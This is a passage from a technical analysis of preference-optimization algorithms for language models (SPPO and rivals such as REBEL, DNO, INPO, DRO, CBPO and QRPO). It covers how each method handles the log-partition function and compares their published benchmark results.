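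At this step size, the value used for log Z matters a great deal. With the estimate from five responses, the targets are +1.6 and −798.4, and the winner's probability falls once g_w · g_l exceeds 0.2% of |g_w|². With the large-sample value, it falls whenever the two gradients are not opposed. Compared with either estimate, the constant η/2 protects well against this drop.

The squared-sum term that SPPO adds to IPO protects the winner much less than the decomposition suggests. Its gradient is zero when both log-ratios are zero, so the first step on a pair with opposite targets is the same as an IPO step, and a pair that causes displacement under IPO also causes it under SPPO. The term begins to act only after the sum of the log-ratios has become negative, and η = 1,000 makes it weak. Suppose the winner's log-probability has fallen by 10 nats and the loser's by 50. The IPO part pushes the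 two apart with weights of +380 and −380. Even after this large displacement, the extra term changes the weights only slightly, to +410 and −350.

At a smaller step size the correction would be strong. With η = 10, the default in TRL, the hard targets are ±5. If the winner's log-probability has fallen by 1 nat and the loser's by 5, the SPPO weights are +6 and 0, so the update acts only to raise the winner. The IPO weights are +3 and −3. SPPO's theoretical advantage over pairwise losses is therefore greatest at step sizes a hundred times smaller than the one Wu and colleagues used.

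Razin and colleagues also tested a more direct remedy, adding a term that trains only on the preferred response. This helped less than removing pairs whose responses were too similar. SPPO also selects pairs, keeping the best and worst of five responses, but it selects them by the judge's scores. Two answers can differ widely in score and still share most of their text, for example when one gets the final line wrong.

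## Other ways to handle the log-partition

The constant η/2 requires no computation, but at η = 1,000 it can differ from log Z by hundreds of nats. Other methods fit the same kind of exponential update without fixing log Z at a guessed value. They cancel it by subtraction, learn it with a second network, estimate it from samples, or change the reward so that log Z is known. Each approach adds bias, noise or computation.

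### Cancelling it with pairs

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, start from the squared loss that SPPO uses, with any reward r in place of the win rate. To cancel log Z, they take two responses to the same prompt and fit the difference:

REBEL loss = [ (1/η) · ( (log-ratio of y) − (log-ratio of y′) ) − ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ) ]²

The first response comes from π_t, and the second from π_t or from a fixed dataset. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that REBEL with win rates as rewards is nearly the same algorithm as SPPO, apart from log Z. (They thank Wen Sun, one of REBEL's authors, for pointing the work out to them.)

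If this loss is zero for every possible pair, each response's log-ratio equals η times its reward plus a number that depends only on the prompt. Because probabilities must add to one, that number must be −log Z, so the exact solution includes the right log-partition without anyone having to compute it. In the earlier example where A always beats B, with η = 10, the target gap between their log-ratios is 5 nats. The only policy with that gap gives A a probability of 99.3%, the same as the exact update, while SPPO's regression gives it 96.2%.

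With real text, training uses only a few response pairs per prompt, and nothing fixes the common level of their log-probabilities. Wu and colleagues therefore object that REBEL and the next method, DNO, may not make the better response more likely, though the evidence they cite concerns DPO. The objection is reasonable when each prompt has one pair, but it isn't an argument for knowing log Z, since SPPO itself makes the winner more likely only because its constant is too low.

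*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) raises a second objection, that a pairwise loss can make one response in a pair less likely when both should become more likely. This can happen when both responses are better than what the model usually writes, for example because a stronger model wrote them. It is rare in SPPO's own recipe, which takes the best and worst of five responses from the current model, because the worst of five is seldom above that model's average.

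Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO), cancel log Z in the same way but fit the difference with a cross-entropy loss. Let D be the win rate of y minus the win rate of y′, and let Δ be the difference between their log-ratios, divided by η. Then

DNO loss = −σ(D) · log σ(Δ) − σ(−D) · log σ(−Δ)

The minimum is at Δ = D, the same condition as REBEL's. (Rosset and colleagues write the step size as 1/η.) They use pairs to reduce variance. Simply leaving out log Z can make the gradient very noisy, and the usual fix, a baseline, has to be re-estimated as the policy and the win rates change. SPPO largely avoids this problem because its baseline of one half needs no estimate.

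The version of DNO run on a language model uses a different loss. Exact win rates were unavailable, so it keeps only pairs with a large margin and treats the winner as certain to win, which turns the loss into DPO's. D cannot exceed 1, so σ(D) is at most 73%, and replacing it with 100% makes the target for the gap infinite instead of finite. Rescaling the step size partly compensates for this.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), remove the win rates from the loss as well. They also add a penalty α for leaving the original model, so that their update is

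π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1−ηα) · π_ref(y|x)^(ηα) · exp( η P(y ≻ π_t | x) )

(They write the step size as 1/η and the penalty as τ.) For each response, take log π − (1−ηα) · log π_t − ηα · log π_ref, and let H be the winner's value minus the loser's. The loss is

INPO loss = ( H − η/2 )²

With α = 0, this is the IPO loss applied in rounds to new pairs from the current policy. The η/2 comes from counting both orders of a comparison, as in IPO, and not from log Z, which has already cancelled.

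The loss can omit the win rates because both responses come from π_t. Each response's opponent is then a random draw from π_t, so a single judgment is an unbiased estimate of its win rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average loss over such pairs differs from the loss with exact win rates only by a constant. This result requires unselected pairs, so it would not hold for pairs made by keeping the best and worst of several responses.

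Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) criticizes SPPO over win-rate estimation rather than pairing. It argues that SPPO relies on a heuristic estimate of the win rate, whose errors may hurt performance. INPO needs one yes-or-no judgment per pair, while SPPO needs ten graded comparisons for five responses. INPO therefore saves computation on each prompt, but single judgments are noisier, so it has to average out more noise across prompts.

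### Learning it with a value network

Pairing is impossible when the data hold one response per prompt, such as a chatbot's answer that a user marked with a thumbs up or down. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, wrote Direct Reward Optimization (DRO) for this case. It trains a second network V, which reads the prompt and outputs one number, together with the policy:

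DRO loss = ½ · [ r(x,y) − V(x) − (1/η) · (log-ratio of y) ]²

The average loss is provably zero only if the policy is the exact update and V(x) equals log Z(x)/η, provided the data cover every response the reference policy could produce. Neither network requires information about the other during training.

For any fixed policy, the best V(x) is the average of r − (log-ratio)/η over the responses in the data. In SPPO this is the moving average described earlier, so a value network would start at SPPO's constant of one half and increase as the average does.

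The proof's assumption about coverage matters in practice. If each prompt has only one response and V can memorize prompts, it can set V(x) equal to that response's reward, which makes the loss zero without changing the policy. DRO therefore works only to the extent that V learns what is typical for similar prompts instead of memorizing each one.

Richemond and colleagues also bound the damage from a wrong V, and their bound applies directly to SPPO. When training uses a fixed V, no response's log-probability differs from its value under the exact update by more than

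2η · (largest value of | (V_best − V) · (1 − growth factor) |)

where V_best is the best V for the resulting policy and the growth factor is the response's new probability divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the data. In the example with A and B at η = 10, the bound for V = 1/2 is 1.77 nats, and the actual error in B's log-probability is 1.74. The bound is nearly tight here. Its proof also contains, in more general form, the equation that Xu and colleagues later solved with the Lambert W function.

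According to a remark after the proof, using one constant for all prompts is harmless only if log Z/η is the same for every prompt and the constant equals it. SPPO fails the second condition whenever the judge has a preference, and it usually fails the first too, because some prompts produce more varied answers than others.

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also trains on single responses and, they say, assumes the same Z for every prompt in a batch. DRO did significantly better on UltraFeedback with T5 models of up to three billion parameters. But KTO's loss also differs from DRO's because it is based on a theory of how people weigh gains and losses, so the result is weak evidence against constant approximations of log Z in general.

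DRO requires a second network and more delicate training. The loss reacts very differently to changes in the two networks, and Richemond and colleagues got better results by multiplying the policy's gradient by η. Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of their experiments, partly because it has no public implementation and partly because joint training loses the simplicity that makes regression attractive.

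### Estimating it from samples

With several responses to each prompt, an average can do the work of the value network. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) (TBA) uses such a group average:

estimated log Z(x) = average over the group of [ η r(x,y) − (log-ratio of y) ]

At the exact update, every term in this average equals log Z, so the estimate is correct. At the start of an SPPO round, the log-ratios are zero and the five win rates average one half, so the estimate is exactly η/2. SPPO uses η/2 for the whole round, while the group average changes with the policy.

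Despite its name, the estimate leads back to pairing. Write e for a response's log-ratio minus η times its reward. Subtracting the group average of e from each response and adding up the squares gives

sum of (e − average e)² = (1/K) · sum over all pairs of (e − e′)²

The right side is REBEL's loss over every pair in the group, up to a constant factor. Using the group average therefore avoids the bias of a fixed constant and, like pairing, does not constrain the average log-ratio. When SPPO trains on the whole group, its loss equals this sum plus K times the square of the average log-ratio.

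A direct estimate of Z behaves differently. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (CBPO), sample 24 responses to each prompt from the original model before training, average exp(r/β) over them, and keep the logarithm of that average for the rest of the run. Here β is 1/η as before. Their loss is

CBPO loss = [ (log-ratio of y) − r(x,y)/β + estimated log Z(x) ]²

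The log-ratio is always taken relative to the original model, so the target for a response does not depend on its source. One buffer can therefore hold correct and incorrect demonstrations, as well as old and new responses.

The estimate of Z is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, because the logarithm is a concave function. Cheng and colleagues bound the gap:

0 ≤ log Z − (average of estimated log Z) ≤ s² / (2 K a²)

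K is the number of samples, s² is the variance of exp(r/β), and a is the smallest value exp(r/β) can take, which is 1 for their rewards. The bias therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/K. An estimate below log Z makes every target for the prompt too high, and SPPO's error is in the same direction.

The usefulness of the bound depends on β. Suppose the model solves a problem 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With 24 samples and β = 1, the bias is at most 0.006 nats. With β = 0.1, the bound is about 910,000 nats, which is too loose to be useful. The actual bias is about 0.67 nats, and most of it comes from the 8% of cases in which none of the 24 answers is correct and the estimate is 0 instead of the true value of 7.7.

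In the CBPO experiments, the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 41.8% on four mathematics benchmarks when CBPO trained only on newly generated answers. PPO reached 41.3% and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, 41.4%. The version of CBPO that used all sources of data reached 44.6%. These runs compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the estimate of log Z. Training uses a total of 40 generated responses per prompt. If that total includes the 24 reference samples used for the estimate, they make up 60% of it, though training reuses them, which offsets part of the extra generation.

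One compromise is to estimate log Z with a larger β than the one used for training. Cheng and colleagues describe an earlier method, A*-PO, that uses β = 0.5 to estimate the value and β = 0.001 to train the policy. Applied to SPPO's win rates for strictly ordered responses, this would give a baseline of 0.58, much closer to SPPO's 0.5 than to the exact 0.993. An estimate at β = 0.5 is also less sensitive to a single unusually high-scoring sample than one at β = 0.001.

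### Changing the reward so that it is known

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), from Matrenok and colleagues, needs no estimate of log Z because it uses a reward for which log Z has a closed form. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from π_ref. Responses with the same reward contribute equally, so Z depends only on how the rewards are distributed and not on the texts.
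2. Replace each reward by its quantile q, the share of π_ref's responses to the prompt whose reward is no higher.
3. If rewards vary continuously, q is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 for responses from π_ref. By definition, 30% of them have a quantile of at most 0.3, and the same holds for every other value.
4. The average of exp(q/β) over a uniform q is the integral from 0 to 1, so

   Z = β · ( e^(1/β) − 1 )

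This value is the same for every prompt, so a single constant is now exact.

Setting β = 1/η turns the formula into (e^η − 1)/η, whose logarithm is the limit that Wu and colleagues derive for SPPO when responses are strictly ordered. The two agree because, if a judge always picks the response with the higher reward, a response's quantile is its win rate against random responses from π_ref. With such a judge and the current policy as the reference, QRPO and SPPO fit the same regression to the same win rates, except that SPPO subtracts η/2 and QRPO subtracts a number close to η when β is small.

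The log-partition sets the quantile above which a response becomes more likely. In SPPO this threshold is always 0.5. In QRPO it is 0.77 at β = 0.1, 0.95 at β = 0.01 and 0.99 at β = 0.001. If the training responses come from the reference policy, SPPO raises the probability of the top half, while QRPO raises the probability of the top 23%, 5% and 1% at these values of β.

Matrenok and colleagues saw this in training. On preference pairs, the chosen responses had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. At β = 0.1, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, while at β of 0.01 and below both became less likely, as expected from the thresholds. When the model trained on its own responses, their overall probability fell at every β from 0.0001 to 0.1.

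Yet their best chat results came at β = 0.0003, far inside the range where both responses lose probability. They attribute this to the model lowering the probability of bad answers more than good ones, and to generalization moving the lost probability to still better answers that are not in the data. Nothing controls where that probability goes, however, and they also saw such runs improve quickly and then degrade sharply. These results weaken Wu and colleagues' argument that the winner's likelihood must rise, at least for a short run on one kind of task, but support their worry about longer or broader training.

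For broad training, Matrenok and colleagues recommend a larger β and several rounds, with new samples and a new reference policy each time. For a fixed reward, N rounds at β lead to the same optimal policy as one round at β/N. This holds only approximately for quantiles and win rates, because they change with the reference policy. SPPO also updates the reference in each of its three rounds, but it uses a small β of 0.001.

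### How hard is direct estimation?

Matrenok and colleagues justify the change of reward with a striking number: at β = 0.1, a reasonable direct estimate of Z would take about 10^40 samples per prompt. They assume that rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. For a large number of samples n, the noise in the estimated log Z is then about

√( ( e^(s²/β²) − 1 ) / n )

With s = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential is e^100, or about 3 × 10^43. Z depends so heavily on rare, very high rewards that any feasible sample will almost certainly miss the ones that matter.

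The number does not apply to SPPO, because its win rates cannot exceed 1. For strictly ordered responses, the same calculation has about η/2 − 1 in place of e^(s²/β²) − 1. If the win rates were known exactly, reducing the noise in log Z to 0.1 nats would take about 400 responses per prompt at η = 10 and about 50,000 at η = 1,000. Estimating log Z at SPPO's step size therefore takes many responses per prompt, but the tail of the reward distribution does not make it impossible.

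QRPO also leaves some noise, which it moves into the reward, because it estimates each quantile from n reference responses, with a standard deviation of √( q(1−q)/n ). For q = 0.9 and three reference responses, the standard deviation is 0.17, which becomes 1.7 nats in the target at β = 0.1 and 173 nats at β = 0.001. With a single reference response, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1. At β = 0.0003, a training response that scores higher than the reference response gets a target of +8 nats, and one that scores lower gets −3,325 nats.

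### QRPO against the pairwise methods

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a DPO variant that divides log-probabilities by response length and drops the reference policy. They fine-tuned a Llama 8B model from the Tülu 3 project and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on the UltraFeedback and Magpie-Air datasets. All four methods learned from the same reward model, ArmoRM, which scored the responses for QRPO and REBEL and ranked the pairs for DPO and SimPO.

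For each algorithm, they trained 225 models. They tried nine combinations of learning rate and β in each of six data settings. The settings differed in whether the model was first trained to imitate the chosen answers and whether the training responses came from the dataset or from the model itself. They selected the best model on a validation set and used three random seeds to compute error bars on the rewards. The table shows the best models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

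| Model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO is clearly ahead on Llama. On Mistral, it leads narrowly on one dataset and ties with DPO and SimPO on the other. Without the length adjustment, DPO and SimPO both beat it by about three points on Mistral with Magpie-Air. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, the Llama model passed 32.7% with QRPO, 30.2% with DPO, 26.1% with REBEL and 22.3% with SimPO.

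These results needed only one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. Using more helped when the model trained on its own responses, but made little difference when a stronger model had written the data. Most of the stronger model's responses beat nearly all the reference responses, so extra samples added little information.

The comparison between QRPO and REBEL is the most informative about the log-partition, because both methods fit the same update to numerical rewards, but REBEL cancels the log-partition while QRPO computes it. QRPO scores 3.7 to 10.3 points higher in all four chat comparisons. However, it also replaces raw scores with quantiles, so the gain may come from the reward rather than the known log Z. Matrenok and colleagues did not include SPPO. A run with quantile rewards and a threshold of 0.5 would have tested SPPO's constant directly, with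 everything else held equal.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Treatment of log Z | Main source of error | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Sets it to η/2 | Constant too low whenever win rates differ | None |
| REBEL | Cancels it between two responses | Common level of the log-ratios left free | At least two responses per prompt |
| DNO | Cancels it, with a cross-entropy loss | As REBEL; the practical version also has no finite target | Win-rate estimates to rank and filter pairs |
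| INPO | Cancels it, with single judgments | As REBEL, plus noise in each judgment | Log-probabilities under the original model |
| DRO | Learns it with a value network | Error of the network on each prompt | A second network, trained jointly |
| TBA | Averages over a group of responses | As REBEL | Several responses per prompt |
| CBPO | Estimates it once from samples | Downward bias, severe at small β | 24 scored responses per prompt |
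| QRPO | Computes it from uniform quantiles | Noise in the estimated quantiles | One to three scored responses per prompt in the main chat runs |

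## What the experiments show

Wu and colleagues reported the first benchmark results for SPPO in 2024, for two small chat models they trained, Mistral and Llama. Both are far behind current models, so the scores are now useful mainly for comparing training methods.

### Chat benchmarks in 2024

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the trained model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers. Before training, this rate was 17.11% for Mistral and 22.92% for Llama. Wu and colleagues also ran DPO and IPO on Mistral in the same three-round loop, with the loss changed and the settings tuned separately for each method.

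| Model and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length after round 3 (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SPPO | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% | 2,163 |
| Mistral, DPO | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% | 2,189 |
| Mistral, IPO | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% | 2,760 |
| Llama, SPPO | 31.73% | 35.15% | 38.77% | 2,066 |

After one round, the three methods are within about a point of each other on Mistral. A win rate near 25% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points if each comparison counts as a win or a loss, so this difference could easily be chance. SPPO's lead comes from the next two rounds, when it keeps improving and the other two end lower than they began. By then the methods also train on different data, because each model writes its own responses.

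Untrained Mistral averages 1,676 characters per answer, so all three methods make answers longer, IPO by far the most. DPO and SPPO end at nearly the same length, which means that length doesn't explain SPPO's lead over DPO. (In their text, Wu and colleagues give IPO's win rate as 25.45% and its length as 2,654 characters. Neither number is in their table, where IPO's best win rate is 23.78%.)

Some of the added length is padding. Wu and colleagues show how successive Mistral models answer a question about a soap-opera character. The first model lists the actors who played him, and the third-round model adds a paragraph of generalities about his romances, business dealings and personal struggles.

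The DPO baseline may also be weaker than it needed to be. Snorkel AI had already released a model trained with three rounds of DPO, and Wu and colleagues used the same starting model, prompts and judge. Snorkel's model scores 26.39%, four points more than the DPO model that Wu and colleagues trained for three rounds. SPPO leads Snorkel's model by only 2.1 points, compared with 6.2 points over their own DPO model.

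### Other benchmarks

MT-Bench has 80 questions with follow-ups, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult user queries and reports a win rate. The Open LLM Leaderboard averages scores on six tests with known answers, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The Mistral models scored as follows.

| Model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | Open LLM Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
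| Before training | 7.51 | 12.6% | 65.74 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 7.21 | 18.7% | 66.67 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 7.49 | 20.4% | 66.75 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 7.59 | 23.3% | 66.40 |
| DPO, round 3 | 7.09 | not reported | 64.52 |
| IPO, round 3 | not reported | not reported | 64.72 |
| Snorkel's DPO model | 7.58 | 20.7% | 66.31 |

SPPO and Snorkel's model score about the same on MT-Bench and the Leaderboard. Wu and colleagues don't know why SPPO's MT-Bench score dropped at first. They suggest that the later decline on the Leaderboard is an "alignment tax", where training on preferences reduces some general ability. Llama's Leaderboard average, however, rose every round, from 68.37 to 70.29. More than half of the gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

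DPO's decline on the Leaderboard comes entirely from GSM8K, where its accuracy fell from 41.9% to 32.3%. IPO's accuracy fell to 37.5%, while SPPO's rose slightly to 42.7%. These results are consistent with pairwise losses making good answers less likely, but Wu and colleagues report no log-probabilities that could confirm this.

### PairRM as the judge

PairRM supplies the preferences for SPPO's game, so a win rate judged by PairRM is the most direct measure of SPPO's objective. By this measure, SPPO beats IPO in the first two rounds, but IPO wins in the third. Both beat DPO in every round.

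Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited a bias in PairRM toward longer answers. Their data give this mixed support. In another test, each model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and PairRM picked the best. For untrained Mistral, the chosen answers were shorter than usual (1,529 characters instead of 1,676). They were also shorter for Snorkel's model, and only 11 characters longer for third-round SPPO. So PairRM doesn't simply pick a model's longest answer, though it may still favor a model that writes longer answers to every prompt.

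Using PairRM to pick the best of 16 responses raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral before SPPO training by 5.3 points. After three rounds of SPPO, the same method raised it by 3.6 points, to 32.13%. Wu and colleagues conclude from the second gain that SPPO had not over-optimized against PairRM. This is reasonable for three rounds, since selecting with PairRM still improved the answers.

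### Win rates from two responses instead of five

Wu and colleagues report only one ablation, the test of K described earlier, in which the win rates come from either all five responses or only the best and the worst.

| Responses in the estimate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Raw win rate, round 3 | Length, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 5 | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% | 31.02% | 2,163 |
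| K = 2 | 23.85% | 26.91% | 28.26% | 28.22% | 1,961 |

The length-controlled results are practically equal by the second round. The raw win rates differ more, probably because the K = 2 model writes shorter answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the win rates. This is unsurprising because at η = 1,000, changing the size of the targets has little effect on training.

The ablation also comes close to varying the constant. With K = 2 the two targets are always equal and opposite, but with K = 5 they need not be. In the earlier example of four equally good responses and one bad one, the K = 5 targets are +100 and −400. With K = 2 they become +250 and −250, which is what the K = 5 estimate would give with a constant of 350 instead of 500. If one response is good and four are equally bad, switching to K = 2 is equivalent to using a constant of 650. These shifts go in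 both directions and may largely cancel over many prompts, so the result doesn't show the effect of raising or lowering the constant for every prompt.

### Later comparisons

Several later papers set SPPO beside a newer method. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after three rounds.

| New method and starting model | Treatment of log Z | Source of the SPPO result | SPPO | New method |
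|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSPO, Mistral | η/2 | Original paper | 28.53% | 35.44% |
| RSPO, Llama | η/2 | Original paper | 38.77% | 43.66% |
| S-SPPO, Llama, original judge | η/2 | Original paper | 38.77% | 40.95% |
| S-SPPO, Llama, newer judge | η/2 | Released checkpoint | 44.79% | 47.46% |
| INPO, a different Llama-3-8B model | Cancels it in pairs | New training run | 32.8% | 42.6% |

RSPO is the SPPO loss plus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Huizhuo Yuan and Quanquan Gu, who worked on SPPO, also co-wrote *RSPO*. *RSPO* justifies the baseline of one half as the mean win rate rather than through the coin-flip limit of log Z.

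On Mistral, the best penalty combined the KL divergence from the new policy to the original with the divergence in the other direction. On Llama, the divergence from the new policy to the original worked best alone, but average length also rose to 2,504 characters. The comparison somewhat favors RSPO, because the kind and strength of its penalty were tuned for each starting model, with ablations published on AlpacaEval itself, while SPPO kept its default settings. A better preference model may also reduce the need for a penalty, since SPPO trained with an 8-billion-parameter preference model did about as well on Llama as RSPO with PairRM.

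For the question of stability, the most useful result in *RSPO* is a new SPPO run on Mistral that continues for nine rounds.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.36% | 24.04% | 1,802 |
| 3 | 29.17% | 29.75% | 2,051 |
| 6 | 28.03% | 30.99% | 2,435 |
| 8 | 22.94% | 28.26% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.47% | 28.57% | 3,402 |

The first three rounds, where the original experiments stopped, roughly reproduce the original results. In later rounds, the length-controlled win rate gradually falls and answers grow much longer, which *RSPO* attributes to over-optimization against PairRM. Reused prompts may have contributed, because the dataset has only three portions and each round uses one, so later rounds repeat prompts.

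The decline is gradual, and the responses don't collapse onto a single answer in the first three rounds, although the earlier theory puts SPPO's baseline exactly at the point where collapse becomes possible. Self-BLEU, a measure of how much 16 answers to the same prompt overlap, rose only from 0.751 to 0.758 over those rounds. When Mistral was trained with the KL penalty used on Llama, Self-BLEU fell from 0.747 to 0.691, so the penalty made answers more varied.

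A χ² penalty for leaving the original model helped much less, raising SPPO's 28.53% to 29.97%.

### Less weight on near-identical answers

S-SPPO changes the targets for pairs of responses that mean nearly the same thing. A small text-embedding model gives the winner and loser a similarity S between 0 and 1, and each win rate then becomes

1/2 + (1 − S) · (win rate − 1/2)

At S = 0.9, targets of ±400 nats shrink to ±40. Shrinking all targets equally would change little at this step size, but shrinking only some of them gives those pairs less weight in training. The formula also depends on the constant being η/2. With any other value, two identical responses would both have nonzero targets of the same sign, and training would push both up or both down. A second term in the loss pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two responses.

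*S-SPPO* reports a headline result of 47.46% for Llama, scored by a newer version of the GPT-4 Turbo judge. With that judge, the released SPPO checkpoint scores 44.79%, six points more than Wu and colleagues reported for the same model. S-SPPO's advantage over SPPO is only two to three points under either judge. In an ablation with the newer judge, adjusting the targets alone gave 46.16% and the second term alone gave 45.20%. The version with neither is the released checkpoint rather than a new run, so small differences in training could account for part of these gains.

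*S-SPPO* also describes a "severe performance collapse" of SPPO on Arena-Hard, where the Llama model's score fell from 31.0% after round one to 29.8% after round three. With 500 queries, the standard error of each score is about two points, so the drop may be noise. S-SPPO's score rose from 30.0% to 31.5% over the same rounds, a similarly small change.

Small changes on GSM8K are just as unreliable. Wu and colleagues found that SPPO lowered Llama's accuracy from 75.9% to 74.9%, but in the evaluation for *S-SPPO*, it rose from 76.4% to 78.2%.

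### A pairwise rival that reverses the ranking

In the table's comparisons, only Zhang and colleagues retrained SPPO alongside the competing method, INPO. They started from a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on example answers, which is weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and replaced PairRM with a preference model built on Llama-3-8B. For INPO, they generated eight responses to each prompt and picked the best and worst through a knockout tournament of eleven comparisons.

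| Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0% | 10.2% | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | 28.5% | 29.6% | 8.29 |
| SPPO | 32.8% | 29.2% | 8.26 |
| INPO without its penalty | 41.6% | 36.5% | 8.31 |
| INPO | 42.6% | 37.8% | 8.43 |

In this comparison, SPPO beats DPO on AlpacaEval and ties with it on the other two benchmarks. INPO scores well above both methods on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. On six academic tests the differences are small, with averages of 58.8 for DPO, 59.5 for SPPO and 60.0 for INPO.

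The row without the penalty is the most relevant to log Z, because INPO without the penalty targets the same update as SPPO. This version of INPO is also very close to the iterative IPO that Wu and colleagues ran. Iterative IPO lost to SPPO by 8.5 points in their experiment, while INPO without the penalty beats SPPO by 8.8 points here, so each team's preferred method came out ahead.

The two experiments use different starting models, judges and tuning. Any of these differences could matter more than the treatment of log Z, so neither result is good evidence for or against the constant approximation. The INPO result does show that a pairwise loss can leave the common level of the log-probabilities free without doing badly.

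Zhou and colleagues compare guarantees across these methods and list none for SPPO with noisy win rates. Their comparison includes ONPO, which uses optimistic mirror descent, a form of the look-ahead updates described earlier. ONPO's average policy needs on the order of 1/ε rounds to come within ε of a Nash policy, while SPPO's needs on the order of 1/ε². Zhou and colleagues also tested their own method, EGPO, which cancels log Z in pairs. They trained language models with EGPO and the baselines for the same number of epochs, and EGPO outperformed the baselines in pairwise win rates under the ground-truth preference. This evaluation measures progress in the game more directly than AlpacaEval, which relies on a separate judge's preferences.

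### The missing test of the constant

Wu and colleagues write in an appendix that tuning the constant could improve results on a given dataset, but they report no run with another value or with an estimate of log Z. Their comparison with IPO doesn't isolate the constant's effect, because SPPO also differs from their IPO runs in its graded win rates, its separately tuned settings and, after the first round, its training data. RSPO and S-SPPO both keep the constant at one half, so their gains over SPPO don't show how other values would perform. The nearest evidence is a mathematics experiment by Xu and colleagues, where the mean reward was more stable than an estimated log-partition, but it used right-or-wrong rewards.

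The direct test would be to store the responses and win rates from a single round, change only the 0.5 in the loss, and train once for each value, which would take little compute. Useful values would include 0.45, which is below the tipping point for collapse, and 0.9, which is close to the estimate of log Z/η from five strictly ranked responses. Recording the log-probabilities of the winning responses would also show whether SPPO makes good answers more likely, as Wu and colleagues argue.

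*S-SPPO* reports that a round on Llama-3-8B takes about 49 minutes to generate and score responses and 16 minutes to train, on eight H100 GPUs. Testing five constants with three random seeds each would take about four hours of training for one round. One round may be too short to show a difference, since SPPO, DPO and IPO barely differed after one round on Mistral. Running all fifteen versions for three rounds would take about 50 hours on the same machine, including generation and scoring.
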